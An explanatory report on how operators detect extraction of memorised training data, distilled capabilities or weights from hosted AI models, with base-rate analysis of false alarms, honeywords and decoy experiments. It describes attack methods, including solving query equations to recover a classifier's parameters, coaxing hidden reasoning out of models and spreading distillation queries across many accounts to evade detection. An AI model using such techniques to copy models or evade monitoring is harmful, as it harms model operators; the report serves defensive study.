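# Detecting attempts to extract training data or weights from deployed AI models

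## What can be extracted from a deployed model, and what detection means

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The companies that build the strongest commercial models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and charge customers to send questions and receive answers. Extraction means taking something from such a model that its operator never agreed to give, such as text the model memorised in training, the abilities people pay for, or the weights. Some extraction requires only an ordinary customer account. Operators try to detect it mainly by planting decoys that reveal a theft and by watching for unusual patterns in what customers send.

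### How a hosted model works

A customer sends the model text, called a prompt, and the model replies with an output. Each prompt sent is one query. People usually type prompts into a chat window, while programs send them through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one computer to another. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing, describes the usual arrangement, in which customers pay per query and see inputs and outputs but not the model's design or weights. Security researchers call this black-box access.

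Every request arrives under an account, which has a payment method and a history. Some users have no account with the operator and instead buy access from a reseller, a business that passes its customers' prompts through its own accounts. The operator then sees the reseller's account and very little about the user.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers typically hide the full text of these steps because it records how the model reached an answer as well as the answer itself, which makes it good training material for a competitor. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several ways to extract the steps, including demanding worked reasoning on hard science problems and giving the model a draft chain of reasoning to correct. In 2026, OpenAI found outsiders collecting hidden reasoning.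 According to its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they had manipulated ordinary interactions with the model and had not broken any encryption or entered a database.

The operator handles the full text of every prompt and output, though it may have promised some customers not to keep them. It also has data about the surrounding traffic. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mentions internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and the timing of traffic across accounts. The operator cannot see what happens to an output after it reaches the customer, which causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

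### Four kinds of loss

The first thing an attacker can extract is memorised training data. With the right prompt, language models can repeat some passages from their training text word for word. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration in which researchers recovered exact training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Later work found that e-mail addresses and phone numbers leak especially easily. The survey formally defines a training item as extracted if at least one of the attacker's prompts produces an output whose similarity to the item exceeds a threshold. A high threshold limits this to near-verbatim copies, and a lower one also includes loose paraphrases, so more items count as extracted. An operator with the training data can look up whether a plausible phone number was memorised or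 made up, but an attacker has to work it out.

A model's abilities can also be copied through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copier writes a large set of prompts x, collects the teacher's outputs M(x), and adjusts the student M′ until its outputs differ from the teacher's as little as possible. Zhao and colleagues express this as minimising the sum of L(M′(x), M(x)) over all the prompts, where L measures the discrepancy. For example, someone who wants a better coding model might give a stronger one thousands of programming tasks and train on the solutions. The Frontier Model Forum also describes copiers who ask the teacher to grade other models' work and explain its criteria, and then train on the explanations.

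Distillation is ordinary practice when the teacher's owner permits it. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download. OpenAI reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to build another model. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of this practice in February 2026. The student never contains the teacher's weights. How much ability it gains depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power they have to train on them.

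Queries can also reveal some of the weights themselves. The clearest case is an old one. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked small models on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims. Take a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns d input numbers x into a probability p:

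p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The model's secret parameters are d weights w and one constant β. The service reported the probability p to high precision, so each query with an input x gives a linear equation in the unknowns, ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. An attacker who sends d + 1 random inputs can, with high probability, solve the resulting equations for every parameter. An attack on a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's service produced an equivalent copy in 70 seconds, using 650 queries. When the service returned only the predicted class, some attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

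Zhao and colleagues judge recovering all the weights impractical for models with billions of them, but think partial recovery is possible. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) cites work from 2024 that recovered parts of production language models. Researchers use "model extraction" for any copying of a model's abilities or parameters through queries, so the term covers both unauthorized distillation and weight recovery.

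The last kind of loss is theft of the complete weight files. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives two routes to an identical copy: breaking into a device, or bribing an employee. Oliynyk and colleagues describe another attack, which read the unencrypted data passing to a computer's graphics processor and rebuilt a neural network exactly. The networks involved were small by today's standards, and the attacker needed access to the hardware. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the operator's prices, limits or safeguards. The theft can happen without any prompts, so a monitor that reads only customer queries would not detect it. Any evidence would be in file access and network transfers.

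### Noticing, proving and preventing

People use "detection" loosely for three different goals. An operator may want to notice an attempt while it is running, in time to stop it, or to prove afterwards that a rival's model contains something copied. It may also want to prevent the loss, for instance by withholding detail from outputs, which doesn't require identifying a thief. Oliynyk and colleagues class monitoring and proof of ownership as reactive and prevention as proactive, and they point out that a reactive method cannot stop a theft on its own.

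An alarm can trigger a preventive measure against one suspicious account. Oliynyk and colleagues think this may be better than applying the measure to everyone, because preventive changes tend to make the model worse for honest customers. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described the same tension in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. She said that AI companies' efforts against misuse in general have had "mixed success" and that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping access easy.

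Limiting how much data distillers extract is a separate task from detecting their attempts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure does not measure the share of distillation attempts that Anthropic notices, which could be higher or lower. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, covers the two tasks separately, with one heading for resistance to reasoning extraction and another for campaign detection and enforcement.

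The main detection tools suit different jobs. A canary string is a unique random string planted in a dataset. If a model can later reproduce it, that is strong evidence, after the fact, that the model trained on that dataset or a copy of it. Researchers also use planted strings to measure memorisation, and Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that models leak them at rates that track the strings' exposure in training. But canaries are a weak alarm for an attack in progress, because a random string is useless to a data thief, who has no reason to look for it.

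A honey record is a realistic fake, such as a nonexistent customer with an e-mail address that nobody uses. It can help the operator detect extraction while it is happening or discover it afterward. If the operator scans outputs for the fake customer's details, a match can raise an alarm while someone is still extracting data. If the scan misses them and a message later arrives at the fake address, the operator learns that the record got out, but perhaps months too late to stop the extraction.

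Query-pattern anomaly detection flags users or traffic whose queries, taken together, differ from normal use. It is suited mainly to detecting an attempt under way. It can detect distillation, which neither kind of planted data is designed to detect, but gives only indirect evidence about any model that someone trains later. None of the three methods prevents extraction until the operator acts on the alarm.

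### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose an operator tests a detector on 1,000 cases and already knows which ones are attacks. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent cases | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 90 out of 108, or about 83%.

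In this example, 17% of alarms are therefore false, even though the false positive rate is only 2%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, which is one in ten in the table. If attacks are much rarer, the detector's precision drops even though its detection and false positive rates stay the same.

Neither of the first two rates means much alone, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Liu and colleagues formalize the aim as maximizing the true positive rate while keeping the false positive rate at or below a chosen ceiling α. They set the threshold using only past innocent traffic, because operators have plenty of it and usually lack labelled examples of attacks.

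In a laboratory test, the researchers make the attacks themselves, so they know how many there were. A company running a deployed model can estimate precision by investigating its alarms, but it never sees the attacks it missed. Any true positive rate it reports is therefore a guess unless it stages its own attacks, and those may not resemble real ones.

### What the detector judges

The rates in the table depend on what counts as a "case". The smallest unit is a single query. Judging each query on arrival lets the operator refuse it before any output leaves, but small error rates add up over many queries. If a detector wrongly flags one innocent query in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 queries a month has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag in that time.

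A traffic window is a batch of queries judged together. It may hold queries from one account or a portion of the traffic from all accounts. Liu and colleagues, who mostly used windows of 1,500 queries, model a window under attack as a mixture in which a fraction ρ of the queries comes from the attacker and the rest from ordinary customers. The signal gets fainter as ρ falls. After an alarm on a mixed window, someone still has to work out whose queries triggered it.

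Accounts are the easiest unit for an operator to suspend, but suspending one by mistake can cut off a paying business. Copiers can respond by opening more accounts, so operators also judge groups of accounts linked by signs such as a shared payment method or traffic that rises and falls together. Anthropic reports that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests, so someone looking at one of those accounts might find nothing odd.

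### When the queries are the same

Anthropic gives an approximate example of a prompt it saw in distillation traffic, which begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. Many paying customers write similar prompts. The queries used in academic extraction methods also resemble ordinary use. According to Liu and colleagues, they draw on encyclopedia-like text, standard reading-comprehension questions and medical questions.

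If a customer and someone copying the model send exactly the same text, any detection rule based only on that text will flag them at the same rate. The true positive rate on such queries therefore equals the false positive rate, and an alarm gives no information about which of them sent the query.

A large number of queries can provide some of the evidence that a single query lacks. If one narrow topic makes up 1% of ordinary queries and 3% of those from someone copying the model, a single query on that topic proves almost nothing. But in a batch of 1,500, ordinary traffic would contain about 15 such queries, give or take 4, and the copier's would contain about 45. Pattern detection works on this principle, and Anthropic relies on something like it when it names high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive structure as hallmarks of distillation. It works less well if the copier spreads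 those 45 queries over 45 accounts.

Innocent customers also send repetitive or patterned queries. An insurer that sorts letters automatically may send one template a hundred thousand times, and a research group that uses a model to grade another model's answers will ask for thousands of explained grades. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every distillation method it lists also has benign uses. Even an intention to train a model is not proof of misuse, since CNAS notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. Two customers could send the same queries, one with permission and one without, and the operator would need to know who they are and what they plan to do with the answers to tell them apart.

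## False alarms when attacks are rare

In the table of invented counts above, one case in ten was an attack. Extractors probably make up a far smaller share of a commercial model's customers, so a much larger share of a detector's alarms would be false. Network defenders met the same problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which check a network's logs or traffic for signs of a break-in. Most of the alarms these systems raise are false.

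### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the standard explanation. It starts with an imaginary site with a few dozen computers and users, which produces about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, belong to an intrusion.

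The remaining premises concern the one security officer who reads the alarms alongside other duties. Axelsson supposes that this officer can investigate only a few alarms and will stop trusting the system if about half are false. Nobody had tested this on intrusion alarms, so he drew on research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the precision. If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate:

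precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are flagged attacks, and the denominator adds the share that are flagged but innocent. In Axelsson's scenario b is 0.00002, so the formula multiplies the true positive rate by 0.00002 and the false positive rate by 0.99998.

Axelsson groups the records into events of ten, which makes 100,000 events a day. A detector that catches both of the day's intrusions but wrongly flags one innocent event in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, so its precision is about 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 leaves one false alarm a day and raises precision to 66%, or 58% if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concludes that, in these circumstances, a useful detector needs a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000 events.

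The assumption about the officer is easier to question than the arithmetic, since one person surely has time for two or three alarms a day even if one of them is false. Axelsson concedes this, but believes that the officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm if precision were low.

### The same arithmetic for customer accounts

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 are extracting training data or weights (these numbers are also invented). A detector with a true positive rate of 90% flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. The number of false alarms among the other 999,800 accounts depends on the false positive rate.

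| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | about 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 180 | about 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 180 | about 100 | 64% |
| 0.001% | 180 | about 10 | 95% |

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 85% of the alarms are false. Catching every extractor would only raise precision from 15% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly b·t, the base rate of extractors times the detection rate, which is 0.018% here.

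The company would not know that there were 200 extractors. The detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 64% if there were 2,000 extractors and under 2% if there were 20.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. By a common rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in n independent innocent cases, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore requires about 30,000 innocent cases with no false alarms. Liu and colleagues reported an average false positive rate of 0.3%, using 50 innocent traffic windows per setting.

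### What one alarm covers

A detector that judges queries one at a time has to be far more accurate than one that judges accounts, because each query is another chance to flag an innocent account. If innocent accounts each send 1,000 queries a month, flagging no more than 0.1% of them each month would require a false positive rate of about one in a million per query, assuming errors are independent.

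Counting traffic windows instead of accounts also changes the base rate. Suppose each innocent account sends 1,500 queries a month, enough to fill one window, while each extractor sends 45,000 and fills 30. The 200 extractors then produce 6,000 of about 1,006,000 windows, or 0.6%, which is thirty times their share of accounts. A detector that flags 90% of attack windows and 0.1% of innocent ones raises 5,400 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 84%.

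But the true alarms all concern the same 200 accounts, while the false ones concern 1,000 different customers. If the company suspended every account with an alarm, about five in six of the suspended customers would be innocent. A developer could truthfully report a precision of 84% by counting alarms, or 17% by counting accounts, for the same month. Axelsson admits to avoiding this issue by fixing the unit at ten records, and thinks that different detectors and kinds of intrusion need different units.

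### Checking the alarms again

One remedy is to check flagged accounts again before acting. For example, the 1,180 alarms from the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate could go to a second detector that confirms 90% of extractors and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent accounts. If the two detectors make errors independently, 162 extractors and 50 innocent accounts remain, and precision rises from 15% to 76%. However, the second detector misses 18 extractors that the first one caught.

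But the 5% applies to innocent accounts in general, and the innocent accounts that reach this check have already looked suspicious. If both detectors react to repetitive prompts, the insurer's letter-sorting template will set off both. If the later detector wrongly confirms half of these innocent accounts, 500 of them remain and precision is only 24%. Checking something of a different kind, such as who the customer is, probably helps more than looking at the same prompts again.

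Some evidence on repeated checks comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor organisations' networks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that decide whether a network alert needs a human analyst's attention. Two of the agents reviewed their own decisions with all their earlier reasoning still available. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. They often reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

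The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it from a separate context, and a judge decides between them. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and did not overturn any correct ones. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the earlier agents, although all ran on the same model.

The test was easy, though, because attacks produced 18% of its alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on innocent activity in the sample. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The comparison between styles of review seems more informative than the headline score.

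### Why anomaly detection disappointed in networks

Network defenders have long used anomaly detection. Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement and found that the anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted that they would perform as well in real use.

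Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so much research on machine learning for intrusion detection had led to so few working systems. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen before than at finding new ones. Errors are also more serious than in many other uses, since a shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, while every false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time. Normal network traffic varies so much, especially over short periods, that odd but harmless events are common. Analysts also need to know whether an event is harmful, and showing that it is unusual does not establish that.

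Sommer and Paxson also stressed that such systems are hard to test properly, partly because realistic public data is scarce. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still did not clearly understand what counts as a low false alarm rate.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a research site with more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. The site's network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day between December 2020 and July 2022, down from about 135,000 a day in the preceding years. Only 0.01% of the alerts in this later period came from successful attacks.

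Another 27% came from attacks that failed. At least 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched the activity it was written for but the activity had a legitimate reason. Outside firms working with the centre to probe its defences caused 2.7 million of these. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

An automated second check would struggle when so few alerts are real attacks. The results of Tsegai and colleagues imply that their system wrongly passed on about 1% of innocent alerts. If one alert in 10,000 were an attack, the system would pass on about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Despite all its alerts, the centre's network monitor also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks on the centre from 2018 to 2022.

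Analysts describe a similar mixture. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's figure, and the researchers concluded that most of those false positives were benign triggers. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data.

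The researchers recruited a small sample through senior managers, so the counts are weak evidence about security centres in general. But the distinction also applies to AI models, where the insurer and the research group that asks for thousands of explained grades would both be benign triggers.

### What false alarms do to analysts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the kind of assumption Axelsson had to make about people. They recruited 52 participants at a university, partly from computer security courses, to play junior analysts, and discarded the data of one who failed an attention check. Each alarm reported that someone had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, and participants decided whether to pass the alarm to a senior colleague. One group saw 25 true and 25 false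 alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86% false).

The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they passed on, with medians of 83% and 86%. But median precision was 80% in the group with fewer false alarms and 33% in the group with more. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer (18.8 minutes versus 13.4).

The base rate, rather than worse judgement, explains most of the drop in precision. On average, the group with equal numbers forwarded 78% of the true alarms with a precision of 80%, which implies that it also forwarded roughly 20% of the false ones. At those same rates, people who faced 7 true and 43 false alarms would have a precision of about 39%. The other group averaged 42%, and both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly.

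So the experiment doesn't support the idea that analysts miss more attacks when more alarms are false, at least when 86% are false and sessions last under an hour. Layman and Roden mention an earlier experiment on phishing e-mails in which people got worse at spotting attacks, but only when 99% of the cases were harmless. That is closer to what operators of a poor extraction detector would see. The longer working time is a drawback at either level.

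A high false positive rate can also lower a detector's true positive rate over time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how maintainers narrow a rule to stop it firing on harmless activity, then leave the exception in place. A later attack that fits the exception will pass unnoticed.

### When evidence accumulates

Axelsson's typical intrusion affects only ten records, whereas someone distilling a model has to query it thousands of times, and each query gives the operator another chance to notice. Axelsson partly anticipates this, acknowledging that an impostor using a stolen account might affect far more records and that the scenario fits such cases less well.

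Requiring repeated alarms can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose the AI company acts only on accounts that set off the alarm in two separate windows. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% per window falls to one in a million across both. The company would then flag 162 of its 200 extractors and about one innocent account.

In November 2021 an attacker took over a server at the supercomputing centre and used it to probe other machines. Yang and colleagues count 1,100 alerts on that server within four hours, compared with 0.14 on the average machine over the same length of time. Single alerts of those kinds would have meant little, but the number of them made the intrusion stand out.

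But errors about the same customer are often not independent. The insurer's template looks the same in June as it did in May, so a detector that wrongly flags the account once is likely to do so again. If half of the 1,000 innocent accounts set off the alarm both times, precision falls back to 24%. More data reduces errors caused by chance, but not those caused by a customer's regular habits.

Waiting for more evidence also gives the attacker time. The server set off no alert before or during the takeover, and analysts cut it off about three and a half hours afterwards. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the delay as something to optimise, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. A distiller who wants 45,000 answers and loses the account after three windows has 10% of them, which may not be worth much. But an attacker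 who wants one memorised phone number may need only one successful prompt. The objection to Axelsson is therefore strong for distillation but weak for extracting single records.

### When the response is cheap

How much precision an operator needs depends on what follows the alarm. Let p be the precision, B the loss that the operator averts by acting against a real extractor, and C the harm it does by acting against an innocent customer. Acting pays on average when p·B is greater than (1 − p)·C, or in other words when

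p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a rightful one prevents, p has to be above 50%. Suppose the company instead slows the account down or asks for proof of identity. If this does a twentieth as much harm to an innocent customer as it prevents when the customer is an extractor, p only has to exceed about 5%, and the detector with a precision of 15% is good enough.

The supercomputing centre already accepts many errors of this kind. Since 2020 it has automatically blocked the internet addresses behind certain alerts, which handled 44.9% of alerts without a human. The researchers counted about four in ten of these alerts as benign triggers. The centre has kept the system and added rules. Even so, almost 14,000 alerts a day remained.

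Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security centres avoid automatic responses because they distrust the alarms and fear disrupting the business. They cite the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware and could have deleted it automatically, but staff had switched that function off. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who did not act on it.

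An AI company would have to apply its mild measure to about 1,000 innocent accounts for every 180 extractors, and some of those accounts would belong to businesses that cannot pause their software for an identity check. A mild measure also tends to prevent less, so B shrinks as well as C. Halving an account's speed doubles the time a distiller needs, but it does nothing about a phone number the model has already given out.

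## What decoys have achieved in computer networks

An operator can also reduce false alarms by watching something that honest users have no reason to touch. Network defenders have planted such decoys for decades, so there is some evidence on how often they catch intruders, but much less on how often honest users set them off.

A honeypot is a fake computer system that lures intruders away from real ones and lets defenders study them. It has to be realistic enough to keep an intruder interested, and its owners have to keep it up to date and stop intruders from using it to attack other machines. Ferguson-Walter, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, argues in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022) that this costs too much for many networks, and recommends cheaper decoys for early warning, such as fake machines that do little more than respond to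 network scans. Honeytokens, which are planted fake data items, are cheaper still. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, gives documents, web addresses and login credentials as examples.

### The argument for decoys

The think tank FDD (2021) illustrates the argument with two user accounts. When defenders see unusual activity on the account of Smith, a real employee, they have to work out whether it indicates a breach. They can respond immediately to activity on the account of Jones, who does not exist, because nobody should be using that account.

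This reasoning depends on four premises:

1. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch the decoy.
2. An attacker cannot tell it from the real thing.
3. The attacker will come across it.
4. The defenders will see the touch.

If honest users do touch the decoy, it raises false alarms. If any of the other premises fails, it misses attacks.

Decoys can raise false alarms. A backup program copies every file it finds, a security scanner contacts every machine, and an employee may open a fake salary list out of curiosity. Suppose this happens once a month, while a real intruder touches the decoy once every two years. Over two years the decoy raises 24 false alarms and one true one, so its precision is only 4%. Axelsson's arithmetic about rare attacks applies to decoys too. But 25 alarms in two years are easy to investigate, whereas the supercomputing centre's network monitor raised about 25,000 a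 day.

An attacker may recognise a decoy by a flaw, such as a service that a server advertises but never lets anyone use. The attacker may also never come across the decoy. An intruder with a stolen password for one database can go straight to it, and a thief querying an AI model may never prompt it for the one fake record in its training data. Defenders can plant more decoys or make them more tempting, but both make honest users more likely to run into them.

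Even when an attacker touches the decoy, the logging may be switched off, or the warning may go to people who do not act on it, as happened at Target. A decoy catches an intruder only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. If 80% of intruders reach a decoy, 70% of those mistake it for a real asset and touch it, and defenders notice 90% of the touches, the decoy catches about half of all intruders. A year without an alarm would then be weak evidence that nobody had broken in.

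### Honeywords

Passwords provide the clearest test of whether attackers can recognise decoys. Thefts of website password files often go unnoticed for years. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) mentions thefts from Dropbox and MySpace that came to light after four and eight years, respectively.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed a way to notice such thefts sooner. A site normally stores each password as a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. A thief with the file can still recover many passwords by hashing guesses until one matches. Juels and Rivest proposed that the site store k hashes for each user, one made from the real password and k − 1 from false passwords called honeywords. They recommend k = 20. A separate, well-protected server, the honeychecker, stores the position of the real password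 in each user's list.

When someone types a password, the site hashes it and looks for a match in the list. If there is none, the login fails. If there is a match, the site sends its position in the list to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if that isn't the real password's position. The real user does not know the honeywords, so whoever typed one has probably seen the stolen file. A thief who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets a list of positions but no passwords.

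This design makes three of the four premises fairly safe. The thief will find the decoys because they are in the same list as the real password. Anyone who tries one on the site goes through the system that checks for them, and an honest user is unlikely to type one by chance. The fourth premise is that the thief cannot pick out the real password. If all k entries look equally plausible, the chance of picking correctly is 1/k. When k is 20, the thief succeeds 5% of the time and sets off the alarm 95% of the time. Juels and Rivest call a method of generating honeywords "ε-flat" if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability ε, so a perfect method would be 1/k-flat.

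Wang and colleagues tested four of the original methods on ten leaked lists containing 104 million real passwords. Each account had 19 honeywords. A basic attacker picked the real password on the first guess 29–33% of the time, and attackers with better statistical models of how people choose passwords did so 34–49% of the time. Those who also knew personal details such as the victim's name and birthday succeeded 57–68% of the time.

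The attackers did so well because the methods make decoys by replacing characters at random, and people do not choose passwords that way. One problem case that Wang and colleagues mention is john1981. Changing its digits at random might produce john4076 and john7312, leaving the real password as the only one that ends in a plausible year of birth. In the lists where the researchers could check, 13% to 51% of users had built their passwords partly from their own personal information.

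These results are far from the ideal 5%, but honeywords could still expose a thief who tries many accounts. If the thief picks correctly 68% of the time and the picks are independent, the chance of never using a honeyword is about 15% over five accounts and 2% over ten. Juels and Rivest wrote that even a 25% chance of catching each attempt could be enough to reveal large-scale use of a stolen file. But a thief who wants one particular account, or who starts with the accounts where the real password is most obvious, is much less likely to be caught.

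Making honeywords more like the real password increases the risk of false alarms. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) considers thieves who already have the same users' passwords from other sites. If the honeywords look nothing like the real password, such a thief can pick out the entry that resembles the victim's other passwords. But if they are very similar to it, anyone who knows the real password, such as a phisher or even the user, can guess a honeyword and raise a false alarm without having seen the password file.

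For passwords that people choose themselves, every method that Huang and colleagues analysed let thieves pick the real password far more often than chance, let outsiders easily trigger false alarms, or both. Storing more honeywords per account generally made thieves easier to catch but also made false alarms easier to trigger. For passwords generated by password managers, a thief who knew several of a user's passwords could often infer the manager's settings and discard any honeywords that did not fit.

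A site can tolerate some honeyword logins before it takes drastic action, but this gives thieves more attempts. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the site makes all its users reset their passwords only after 10,000 honeyword logins. Wang and Reiter instead suggest that the site select each possible password as a honeyword independently, with a fixed probability, so that it can set the rate of false alarms in advance.

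*Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major authentication platform had adopted honeywords after more than a decade of research. The figures above therefore come from simulated thefts and are weak evidence of how often honeywords would catch thieves in practice.

### Professional attackers and decoy machines

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 130 red-teamers, people whom organisations hire to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Each worked alone on a private copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but ran no real services, so every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers told one group with decoys and one without, "There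 may be deception on the network."

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed one day's attacks by 123 of these people. The last column of the table covers EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows machines. The researchers had deliberately left several machines vulnerable to it.

| Group | People | Successful break-ins reported, average | EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average |
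|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

All 60 people who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the true miss rate for similar attackers is at most about 5%. The first alert came after an average of 21 minutes without the warning and 12 minutes with it.

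But the experiment made the decoys very hard to avoid. Half the machines on the network were decoys, and a single packet of data sent to one of them raised an alert. Anyone who scanned the whole network would have touched dozens of decoys, but an intruder who already knew which server to attack would not need to scan.

The study also did not measure false alarms. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues write that decoy alerts have few false positives "by design", since no legitimate user or service would interact with a decoy. The experiment could not test this first premise of the argument because no ordinary employees were working on the simulated network.

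The decoys fooled people. Of the participants' commands that contained a machine's address, 52% included a decoy's, about what would be expected if participants had chosen machines at random. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

The table suggests that decoys also slowed attackers down, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who faced decoys had twice as many machines to examine, which would have slowed them down anyway. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reply that extra targets are part of how decoys work. Several of the differences only just reached statistical significance, and the paper omits non-significant comparisons for lack of space. The researchers found evidence that 13 participants without decoys and 6 with them stole valuable files. They call this difference significant in their discussion section,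 but it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

Warning people without planting any decoys had no statistically significant effect. Among participants who faced decoys, 11 of those warned tried to log in to one, compared with 22 of the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think warned participants rushed to look for the deception, which would explain their earlier first alerts, and then made less progress. They may also have become warier of logging in to suspicious machines. This makes little difference for detection, because they had all already set off alerts.

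The warning was vague, but an earlier pilot gave attackers much more information. Ferguson-Walter describes how a team of three experts attacked a working research network four times, roughly six months apart. The first time, they did not know about the decoys, which were 19% of the machines but received 83% of the attempted break-ins. The team had targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable. Before the last attack, the researchers gave them the decoy system's user guide. The team then knew what triggered an alert and was able to avoid detection, but had to use slower, older methods and send no packets.

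One team is too few to estimate a detection rate, and its members had already had three rounds of practice. Still, the pilot makes it doubtful that the perfect score in Tularosa would hold for attackers who had read the manual. Slower attacks give defenders more time only if something else detects the intruder.

In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested deception on individual computers and found that it stopped some participants from completing an assigned data theft. According to Ferguson-Walter's summary, participants spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines. These results are about obstructing attackers and do not include detection or false alarm rates.

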